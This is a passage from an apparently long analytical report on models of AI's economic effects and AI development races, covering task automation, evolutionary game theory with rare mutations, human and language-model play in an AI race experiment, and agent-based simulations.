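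With a single σ, every task is also equally hard to do without. Restrepo instead separates essential work, such as producing food and energy, from work that can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth, such as crafts or hospitality. If the jobs machines cannot do are of the second kind, they will not slow the economy much. Jones and Tonetti also keep the list of tasks fixed. They tried allowing new products that require new tasks, but left this out because it made the model much more complicated while giving many of the same predictions.

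### What economic data can reveal

Income statistics offer some support for weak links. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. We would expect this if σ were below 1 and computers were getting cheaper faster than they were taking over new tasks. A sustained rise in the share would suggest that automation had begun to outpace the fall in prices.

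Labor's share of income has changed much less than the division of tasks:

| Year | Tasks automated | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 58% |

Two opposing forces can explain this in their model. Automating more tasks lowers labor's share, while improving the machines on tasks already automated raises it. The drop after 2000 could mean the first force has become stronger. But Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so higher profit margins would look the same in their data. Hall found this kind of error in Solow's measure of productivity.

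It would also take years to distinguish the models using productivity statistics. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the spread of computers. The computer calibration starts at 4.2%, already above that trend. Several years of growth near 2% would be evidence against that calibration, but would not rule out a later acceleration.

Tests of AI systems show changes sooner, but a high score on one task may have little economic effect. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam from Anthropic, the company that made the model. He also notes that in 2016 Hinton advised against training more radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

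Tests on complete paid projects are more informative because an agent has to get every essential step right. If a project has ten such steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 35% of projects, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes about 90%. So the completion rate can rise very quickly once the weakest steps improve. These tests still exclude work that can't be handed over as a computer file, and they don't measure whether customers would buy more of the work once it became cheap.

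None of these measures can yet show whether automation will stop before it reaches the last task. In the historical calibration, a path that ends with machines doing every task is indistinguishable for about 75 years from one that ends with people keeping 3% of tasks. Researchers could learn more by studying the hardest tasks directly, for example by tracking how much it costs to have a robot rewire an old house and how quickly that cost falls.

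## Does competition leave only the most competitive strategies?

Most of the race models discussed so far assume that developers work out their best choice. In evolutionary game theory, players instead copy others who seem to be doing better. The arguments that selection will shape AI rely on a similar process, and in many models of this process one strategy takes over the whole population. Sometimes that strategy does beat all the others, but in other cases the result follows from assuming that new strategies almost never appear.

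### How strategies spread

Suppose 100 developers each follow a fixed strategy, such as always being safe, and each earns its average payoff against the others. At every step, one developer compares itself with another, both chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

chance of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the other developer's payoff minus the first developer's, and β (beta) is the strength of selection. If the other developer earns 1 more, the chance that the first copies its strategy is 50% when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and almost 100% when β is 10. When β is low, worse strategies often spread by luck.

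Now and then, a developer ignores everyone else and picks a strategy at random. The probability of this at each step is the mutation rate, μ (mu). For a company, a mutation would be an experiment or a mistake.

In a very large population, luck averages out. Modelers then often use the replicator equation, which for two strategies A and B is

growth of A's share = A's share × B's share × (A's payoff − B's payoff)

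Change stops when one strategy has disappeared or when both have the same payoff. The standard equation omits mutation, although mutation is a main source of the variety that selection works on, as Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) point out in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation*.

### The rare-mutation limit

Smaller populations are harder to analyze because luck matters and there are many possible states. One hundred developers can divide themselves among three strategies in 5,151 ways. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2018) gives the example of two populations of 20 players, each with four strategies. Together they have about 3 million possible states, and finding how often each one occurs means solving about 3 million equations.

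*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a simpler way to analyze these models when mutations are rare. When all developers use the same strategy, copying changes nothing until a mutation occurs, meaning that one developer tries something new. If no other mutation occurs, the new strategy must eventually take over or die out, even if only by luck. When mutations are rare enough, this almost always happens before the next one, so the population becomes uniform again.

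The modeler therefore needs only one number for each possible switch:

chance of switching from all A to all B = chance that a B appears × chance that a single B takes over

The modeler can use these numbers to calculate how much time the population spends in each uniform state. Tracking only the uniform states reduces the 5,151 states to three, and Veller and Hayward's 3 million to 16. Modelers still use this approach, called the rare-mutation limit, for AI. *Trust or Check?* (2026), for example, applies it to users' trust in AI systems.

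The shortcut treats every mixture of strategies as temporary. Fudenberg and Imhof note that with three strategies, whatever happens while all three are present has no effect on the answer.

### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game shows what this can leave out. Two animals, each acting as a hawk or a dove, meet over food worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A dove gives way to a hawk, so the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight and injure each other, and get −1 each on average.

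If a share *x* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk = 2 − 3x

dove = 1 − x

Hawks do better than doves when fewer than half the animals are hawks, and worse when more than half are. The replicator equation therefore leads to an even mix that lasts forever. Competition doesn't eliminate either strategy, because each has an advantage when it is rare.

In the rare-mutation limit, the same game produces a population that is either all hawks or all doves. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) shows that the two outcomes are equally common if the model lets animals meet themselves, which simplifies the arithmetic. If they can't, hawks have a small advantage, and with β = 0.1 the population is all hawks about 55% of the time.

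| | Lasting mix | Switching between extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Share of hawks at a given moment | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| Meetings that end in a fight | 25% | 50% |
| Average payoff | 0.5 | 0 |

The average share of hawks is the same in both columns, but there are twice as many fights in the second.

### How rare mutations have to be

Without mutation, chance will eventually eliminate one strategy from even a stable mix. The table shows how long this takes on average, starting from an equal mix of hawks and doves, if β is 1 and each player considers copying someone once a month.

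| Players | Average time until the mix ends |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 months |
| 20 | 24 years |
| 100 | About 4 billion years |

For the limit to be accurate, the next mutation has to take much longer than this to arrive. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, prove that in games with a stable mix, the highest acceptable mutation rate falls exponentially as the population grows. For 100 players in this example, it is well below one in a trillion. In all other games with two strategies, it is enough for the rate to be small compared with

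1 ÷ (N × ln N)

where *N* is the number of players and ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 1 in 460 for 100 players. The same condition is enough for every two-strategy game if selection is very weak, with β no larger than roughly 1 ÷ N. Wu and colleagues only conjecture that their result extends to games with more strategies.

When mutations are more common, the population can spend much of its time in a stable mix of strategies. *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Harper and Fryer, 2013) gives an example with 60 players, three strategies and a mutation rate of 2.5%, in which the most likely states include a mix of all three strategies.

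Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so the limit is less far-fetched for them than for a population of 100. Five companies could all end up with the same strategy by luck within a year. But the limit also requires that none of them try a different strategy for years, and AI companies change their policies more often than that.

### Three zones in a short race

Han and colleagues use the rare-mutation limit in their model of a race between safe, unsafe and conditional developers. Conditional developers start out safe and then copy their rival. Let *s* be the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones, and *p* the unsafe developers' chance of disaster.

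In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If two safe developers earn 0.5 each per round, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s × (1 − p) | s × (1 − p) ÷ 2 |

Unsafe developers finish sooner, so they earn more per round if they avoid disaster. Conditional developers do no better than safe ones against an unsafe rival, because they are already behind by the time they respond.

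Two comparisons divide the possible risks into zones. Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behavior will spread, Han and colleagues ask which does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A strategy that passes this test is called risk-dominant, and in a large population it is more likely to take over from the other strategy than the reverse. Adding up each row of the table shows that safety passes when

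p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The innovation zone is below 0.33, where unsafe behavior spreads and developers earn more because of it. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where safe behavior spreads and developers earn more by being safe. In the dilemma zone between them, unsafe behavior spreads even though all developers would earn more by being safe. Han and colleagues therefore recommend regulation only in the dilemma zone.

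With *N* developers in each race, the first threshold stays the same, but the second becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A larger race is more likely to include an unsafe developer who beats all the safe ones.

| Speed of unsafe developers | Dilemma zone, 2 developers | Dilemma zone, 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
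| 2 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.96 |

The zones are based only on what developers earn. At a speed of 1.5, a technology with a 30% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone, where Han and colleagues think regulation could do harm. But if each disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, the lower threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. Developers would behave as before, so the upper threshold would stay at 0.78, and the technology would fall in the dilemma zone instead.

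### Why the advice changes in a long race

When the prize is very far away, developers care mostly about the income they earn each round. In the paper's main example, they share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and safety costs 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each, while two unsafe developers earn 2 each, or 2 × (1 − *p*) on average if *p* is the probability of disaster. They would earn more if both were unsafe whenever *p* is below 0.5. Their speed doesn't affect this threshold, because two equally fast developers still split the same market.

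Conditional developers do much better in a long race because they lose a little in the first round against an unsafe rival and then match it afterward. In this model, they are risk-dominant against unsafe developers when *p* is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safe behavior therefore tends to prevail even though unsafe behavior would give developers higher payoffs. This is the reverse of the short-race dilemma, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to take risks in this range.

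Monitoring can remove this reversed dilemma. An unsafe developer earns nothing in any round when it is caught. If regulators catch each unsafe developer at least 71% of the time, developers earn more when all are safe, whatever the risk of disaster.

The case for encouraging risk also depends on a questionable payoff. A conditional developer facing an unsafe rival works unsafely for nearly the whole race, yet the payoff table gives it no risk of causing a disaster itself. This conflicts with the model's rule that risk rises with the share of unsafe work. If the conditional developer ran the same risk as its rival, it would be risk-dominant only when *p* was above 0.5, and the reversed dilemma would disappear. Han and colleagues find that the dilemma also disappears when one developer's disaster wipes out its rival's earnings.

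### What depends on the limit

The threshold of 1 − 1/s comes from comparing the earnings of two uniform populations, so it doesn't depend on mutation. The same is true of the 0.5 threshold in a long race.

The threshold of 1 − 1/(3s) is also fairly reliable if developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Antal and colleagues prove that, in a large class of two-strategy models, the same condition determines which strategy is more common at any mutation rate and selection strength. Han and colleagues are therefore right that the limit doesn't affect this result.

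Adding the conditional strategy matters because, with more than two strategies, the condition for a strategy to do well under weak selection can change with the mutation rate (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008, *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*). If developers in the short race experimented almost constantly, the three strategies would stay about equally common, and two out of three rivals would start out safe. Unsafe developers would then earn 5/6 × s × (1 − p) on average, and the others would earn 1/3. At a speed of 1.5, the threshold for p would fall from 0.78 to 0.73. This shift is partly due to how the modeler counts strategies, since two of the three begin with safe behavior.

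These results also assume that developers are equally likely to experiment in either direction. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, with ten players and three strategies, a population spends 6% of its time using one of the strategies. When players using that strategy become 100 times less likely to try another, this rises to 87%. If safe companies often try cutting corners but unsafe ones rarely try being careful, unsafe behavior could prevail even in the compliance zone.

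The limit also doesn't show how long change may take. At a disaster risk of 90%, the replicator equation predicts that safety will spread in a short race only if at least 18% of developers are already safe, and that otherwise everyone will become unsafe. A smaller share of safe developers can grow past this threshold by chance, but with the settings that Han and colleagues use to illustrate the compliance zone, only about one in 1,000 always-safe newcomers would take over an unsafe industry. A government that relied on the long-run result could wait a very long time for safety to spread by itself. The model also assumes that developers can run the race many times and learn from one another's results, which they could not do in a single race to the first transformative AI.

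In a short race, the replicator equation has no stable mix of safe and unsafe behavior, so the rare-mutation limit doesn't leave one out. But in a long race with no monitoring and a 40% risk of disaster, the replicator equation leads to a stable mix of 80% conditional and 20% unsafe developers. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, the rare-mutation limit gives an industry that is all conditional about 73% of the time, all unsafe 14% and all safe 13%. Always-safe developers could not survive in the stable mix, because they would earn 0.92 per round while the others earned 1.2.

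Neither calculation is clearly better here. An unsafe newcomer in a conditional industry earns only 0.2 more than the others, which at β = 0.1 raises its chance of being copied from 50% to 50.5%. Random chance could soon end the mix of strategies among 100 developers, but not in a much larger population. The mix would also disappear if conditional developers bore the risk of their own unsafe work.

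*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) suggests that the limit may still identify which strategy is most often in the majority when mutations are common. That would help someone choose between two policies, but it wouldn't show whether a minority of unsafe developers was always present. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for example, more mutation and weaker selection move the population away from uniform states.

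Modelers can check whether the rare-mutation limit hides a stable mix of strategies by also running the replicator equation. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) did this for a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let a shared prize grow. In the rare-mutation limit, two of the strategies could each invade the other, which suggested that they might coexist. Under the replicator equation they did, in a stable mix of 60% optimistic players and 40% who did not try to predict their opponent.

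## How people and language models play AI race games

Researchers have tested the assumptions behind race models by paying people to play an AI race game and giving the same game to language models. People behave less extremely than the theory predicts. Several language models behave more uniformly than people, but they don't all go to the same extreme.

### Errors that depend on their cost

Bounded rationality means making decisions with errors, limited foresight or rules of thumb. One common approach assumes that people seldom make expensive mistakes but often make cheap ones. Someone choosing between two options then picks the better one with probability

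1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × Δ))

Δ (delta) is the gap between the two payoffs, and λ (lambda) measures how precisely the person responds to it. Evolutionary models use the same formula for copying, but here it describes a player's own choice.

In this example, the laboratory earns 3 per unit of speed and 2 per unit of safety, and must choose between all speed and all safety. The table shows how often it chooses speed as the reward for speed changes.

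| Reward for speed | No errors | λ = 5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 100% | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| 2.2 | 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 1.9 | 0% | 38% | 48% |

If λ is 1, a tax that lowers the reward from 3 to 2.2 reduces the chance that the laboratory chooses all speed from 73% to 55%, so trying a small tax would give some evidence about the effect of a larger one. Each decision is still at a corner, but the laboratory's average behavior changes gradually as the tax rises.

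*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended this idea to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes errors of this kind and correctly anticipates how often the others will make them. As the errors shrink, the quantal response equilibrium approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) applies quantal response equilibrium to a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 3.5 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, nobody cooperates. With λ = 0.4, the predicted cooperation rate is about 22%, and participants in an experiment with these payoffs cooperated 20% to 25% of the time.

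Players who make errors can still end up near a corner. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 2 and a hare is worth 1, each hunter has more reason to go after the stag if the other is likely to do so. With λ = 5, there is one stable equilibrium where both choose the stag 99% of the time and another where they choose it less than 1% of the time. These near-corners disappear only when λ is 2 or less, and each hunter is then equally likely to choose either animal. A race structured like a stag hunt could therefore stay close to full speed even if developers made occasional mistakes.

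Quantal response equilibrium may also explain too much. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that a modeler who may choose any pattern of errors can fit any behavior in any game of this type. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally assume the same pattern of errors for every option. Under that assumption the theory can be wrong, as it would be if most people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

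Level-k models instead limit how many steps of reasoning people take. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, and so on. A level-1 developer therefore chooses the strategy that does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Han and colleagues used the same test to predict which behavior would spread. Everyone above level 0 still makes an all-or-nothing choice, so these models produce a mixture only if people reason to different depths.

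*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared these approaches using ten sets of experimental data. The behavioral models predicted people's choices better than ordinary equilibrium did. The best of the five established models assumed that people reason to a limited depth and make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

### A race between pairs of people

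Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested an AI race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the task. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. Unsafe steps also paid more in each round:

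| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of steps that were unsafe

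The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, someone who won after taking unsafe steps in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind faced no risk.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han publicly recorded their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they were unsafe in the race. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose unsafe steps 56% of the time in both groups, and their gambling choices did not clearly predict how often they did so.

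The clearest other pattern Domingos and Han found was that people tended to follow their rival. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one. For someone who would otherwise take an unsafe step half the time, that would raise the chance to about 70%. People who began with an unsafe step were also somewhat more likely to take unsafe steps later.

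The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant. In another version, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant. After a player's own unsafe step, the estimated effect is reversed, and leaders are more likely to be unsafe again.

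Domingos and Han found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. But the response to a rival's last move fits a large body of research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where people often copy each other. This response favors models like Fudenberg and Koh's, in which rivals can respond to each other, over one-shot models.

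### Why a noisier model fits better

To explain the results, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, in equilibrium both players choose the unsafe option in almost every round. At 90%, both start safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses the unsafe option.

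Playing safe whatever the rival does is never an equilibrium in this model, because the rival can take one unsafe step, play safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this rival has a 10% chance of a setback and can expect to earn about 99, while two safe players earn 59 each.

The reference version of the model uses strong selection (β = 2) and a mutation rate of 0.02. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's predictions, which are very different from what people did.

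| Maximum risk | Unsafe steps, reference model | Unsafe steps, people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

A government that trusted the reference model would expect almost no change from raising the risk to developers from 10% to 60%, but almost complete safety from raising it to 90%. In the experiment, unsafe steps fell modestly when the risk rose from 10% to 60% and did not fall further when it rose to 90%.

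Even the modest drop is uncertain. Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The model fits people much better with weak selection (β = 0.01) and a mutation rate of 0.05. With selection this weak, when players compare results with someone who earns 50 more, they copy that person only 62% of the time, instead of practically always. Better strategies then spread slowly and new ones keep appearing, so the prediction moves away from populations in which nearly everyone does the same thing and toward lasting mixtures of strategies.

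This is good evidence against the uniform populations in the reference model, but much weaker evidence that selection produced the mixture. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all steps would be unsafe. Adding noise moves the model toward that figure, and people's choices were already close to it. Domingos and Han also set the higher mutation rate themselves to represent noise, then looked for the best-fitting value of β. Each participant ran only one race, so nobody could switch to a strategy that had earned more in an earlier race. The mixture could have come from people arriving with different ideas about how to play.

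### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same race to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, play was unsafe 17% of the time for GPT-5 nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4 nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%.

The average across the seven language models is about half, which looks similar to the average for people. Individual people, however, ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe at every risk level, while most models stayed within a narrow band. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, they found all 11 among people. GPT-5 nano's races fell almost entirely into three of the patterns, and Claude Opus 5's into two.

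The language models also responded differently to risk. These are the shares of unsafe steps for five of them, based on ten races per model at each risk level:

| Language model | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
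| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to a corner solution. It played unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when the maximum was 90%. Since it played unsafely only a third of the time overall, it must also have played safely in most rounds at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts almost constant unsafe play.

This pattern would make sense for two players who wanted the best joint result. If both are always safe, each can expect 59. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 61.2 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27.2 when it is 60%. Claude Opus 5 may not have worked this out, but its choices show that a language model can behave in an all-or-nothing way without following the equilibrium.

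Pham and colleagues also added a description of the company's executive to the instructions. Changing this description from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company that used such a system could therefore shift its play from one extreme to the other by changing a sentence in its instructions, perhaps without intending to.

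A language model can also give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always look up the payoffs for a round. But it was right only 22% of the time when it had to update the state of the race, and 17% when it had to calculate an expected payoff.

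In a related test, Pham and colleagues renamed the two options P and Q and changed the story around the game. Qwen again failed to keep track of the race, and its rate of unsafe play varied by up to 34 percentage points between versions with identical rules. These results don't show whether the other seven models understood the race. Their consistency could reflect a strategy or just a habit of answering in a particular way.

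### Would AI agents make extreme models more accurate?

If AI agents took over more decisions from people, companies might behave more like the players in formal models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites evidence that more capable language models play more predictably and closer to equilibrium. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. People pick about 37 on average, and leading language models about 18. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites a similar finding for bargaining games, where better reasoning moved language models toward equilibrium but not toward typical human behavior.

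Companies that rely on copies of the same system could also make less varied choices than companies that rely on different people. Suppose 100 companies each follow a different human adviser, and each adviser independently recommends unsafe development 56% of the time. About 95% of the time, between 46 and 66 of the companies would be unsafe. If all 100 companies instead followed one language model that always gave the same answer, either none or all of them would be unsafe. An industry that used several language models could still end up with a mixture of safe and unsafe companies, although each company's choice would be a corner solution.

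Uniform behavior isn't necessarily equilibrium behavior, though. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players, each starting with 40 units, contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120, there is some chance that everyone loses what they kept. Reaching the target leaves the group better off only if this chance is above 50%.

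Four of the five language models contributed about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, which gained them nothing. Several could correctly identify which option paid more, yet they hardly changed their contributions. A formal model that assumed these agents respond to incentives would therefore mispredict their behavior, even though it was very regular.

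This regularity also made some groups fragile, because players who each contribute exactly a sixth of the target leave no margin for error. When Huynh and colleagues mixed different language models in a group, a single player that held back in the final round could make an otherwise successful group miss the target.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) similarly found in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that language models use some of the same rules of thumb as people but apply them more rigidly and adapt less as a game changes. Newer systems may adapt better, which could make their choices more or less extreme, depending on the payoffs. In a race with a maximum risk of 60%, an agent that simply played the equilibrium would act unsafely almost all the time, more often than the people in the experiment did.

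Human behavior therefore supports models that allow mixtures and gradual responses, while AI agents could make models with sudden jumps more useful. But to predict which corner an agent would choose, a modeler would have to test that agent with the instructions its company gave it.

### From a small game to companies and states

The prize of 100 in the human experiment was worth £2. A company deciding whether to delay a major AI system has far more at stake and more time to think. In a quantal response model, larger stakes move choices back toward the corners if λ stays the same. With λ = 0.1, a player picks the better option 52% of the time when the payoff gap is 1 and almost always when it is 100.

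Evidence from other games suggests that higher stakes bring people's choices only partly into line with theory. In the centipede game, players take turns choosing whether to stop or let the prize grow. In theory the first player should stop immediately, but fewer than 10% of people do so in ordinary experiments. Goeree and colleagues report that people stopped earlier when they could win thousands of dollars, but most still did not stop at once.

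A modeler also can't take the level of error from an experiment, because estimates of λ differ by a factor of about ten between games, according to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023). Participants knew every payoff and saw their current risk on the screen, but nobody can tell a company its exact chance of causing a disaster, and having more money at stake doesn't make that chance easier to estimate.

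In the experiment, an unsafe winner could ruin only itself and a player who fell behind was safe, whereas in Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster harms both rivals. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make people hold back. It also left out employees, regulators and any chance for rivals to talk, all of which role-playing exercises with experts can include.

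A laboratory game is better suited to testing whether a mechanism in a model works when people face it. If clearly stated incentives don't produce a predicted jump in a simple game, a government has less reason to count on that jump in a complicated industry. A government can also learn more from differences between groups than from the level of unsafe behavior in any one group. The 56% figure is almost no help in predicting how often AI companies will cut corners, but a version of the game where some pairs faced inspections or had to announce their plans could show whether either measure stops unsafe behavior from spreading between rivals.

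It would help if a separate team ran that experiment. Han led the original race model and also worked on the human experiment and the studies by Pham and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues. All of this work except the Huynh study uses much the same game, so anything unusual in the game's payoffs, such as the safety of finishing second, could affect all of those results.

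## Do agent-based models and war games change the advice?

A two-player laboratory game leaves out most of what surrounds a real company, including its other rivals, its customers and its government. Agent-based models and war games include some of this. An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many actors who follow explicit rules. In a war game, people play the parts of governments or companies.

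### How an agent-based model works

The modeler starts by creating a population of agents, such as 1,000 companies, each with its own size, strategy or other characteristics. The modeler then writes rules for how they behave, such as "lower prices by 5% if inventory is above the target". Next, the modeler places the agents in a market, on a map or in a network, and decides in what order they act. The computer applies the rules, updates each agent's situation and repeats this for as many steps as the modeler wants. Most of these programs use random numbers, so modelers run them many times and report averages.

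An agent-based model can be run without solving an equation for the final outcome. The agents may settle into an equilibrium or keep changing forever. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, recommend the method for dropping assumptions that economists make only to keep their mathematics solvable. Standard models often have one representative actor, or a few types who are equally likely to meet anyone. In a simulation, every agent can be different, deal only with its neighbors and use rules of thumb.

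Models without these assumptions can still produce corner solutions. Schelling's checkerboard city, which Axtell and Farmer describe as perhaps the best-known agent-based model in economics, ends up sharply segregated.

### Developers on a network

Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated the race game of Han and colleagues with developers who compete only with their neighbors. Each developer starts with a random strategy, either always safe or always unsafe. It plays the game with every neighbor and adds up its payoffs. Developers then tend to copy neighbors with higher totals.

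They tried three kinds of network. In a complete network, each of 100 developers competes with all the others. In a lattice, 1,024 developers sit on a grid and each competes with four neighbors. In a scale-free network, 1,000 developers have about four links on average, but a few hubs have many more.

The lattice gave almost the same results as the complete network, even with eight neighbors instead of four. In short races on scale-free networks, however, safe behavior survived over a much wider range of risks, and the dilemma zone, where developers need regulation to act safely, shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another.

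An example shows how hubs can help. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, have a 50% chance of disaster and compete for a prize worth 100 per round. A developer earns this much from each rival:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

A safe hub with 40 rivals, half of them safe, earns 1,000. An unsafe rival with only two links earns at most 150, so it copies the hub. Once all 40 rivals are safe, the hub earns 2,000. An unsafe hub earns 2,250 at first, but only 1,500 after its rivals copy it. Developers who can see both hubs will then copy the safe one.

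Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried dividing each developer's payoff by its number of links. This removed most of the effect, and scale-free networks behaved much like the others. In the example, the safe hub would earn only 25 per rival at first, while an unsafe developer with two safe rivals would earn 75, so nobody would have a reason to copy the hub.

Hubs therefore help only if a company that competes in 40 races can win 40 full prizes. That might be true of a company selling different products in 40 markets, but it is much less plausible in a race to the first transformative AI, where there may be only one prize and each company has limited chips and researchers. The leading AI companies also compete directly with one another, which is closer to a complete network.

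In long races, hubs tend to be unsafe. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that keeping just the largest hub safe, one developer in 1,000, made the whole population safe in most runs. But in this test, customers detect an unsafe developer 60% of the time and refuse its product. With a 30% risk of disaster, a safe developer does better than an unsafe one against either kind of rival. In the paper's payoffs, it gets about 1 per round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets 0.7 and 0.9.

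A developer therefore earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does. Unsafe behavior can still survive because small developers copy whoever is richest. An unsafe hub with 40 unsafe rivals earns 36 per round, while a safe developer with two unsafe rivals earns about 4 and so copies the hub. One hub committed to safety can break this pattern, but the result does not show that it could overcome a real incentive to cut corners. In short races, where that incentive exists, the effect depends on converting enough of the hubs. In a long race, a committed hub can also make every developer behave safely when the risk is so low that developers would earn more by being unsafe.

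### Simulated markets for AI workers

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that existing models of AI development concentrate on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. Some recent simulations model ordinary markets instead. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulates 300 people looking for work at 25 firms and then lets AI systems apply for the same jobs. People need time to find openings, while AI systems see every opening at once and apply to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. They also replace a person with an AI system if the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal.

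The arrival of AI raises unemployment by 23.7 percentage points if firms cannot change their number of positions, but by only 4.1 points if they can expand. The rise is 7.2 points when demand for the firms' products responds weakly to lower prices, and 0.3 points when it responds strongly. AI systems end up with about a third of the jobs in both cases.
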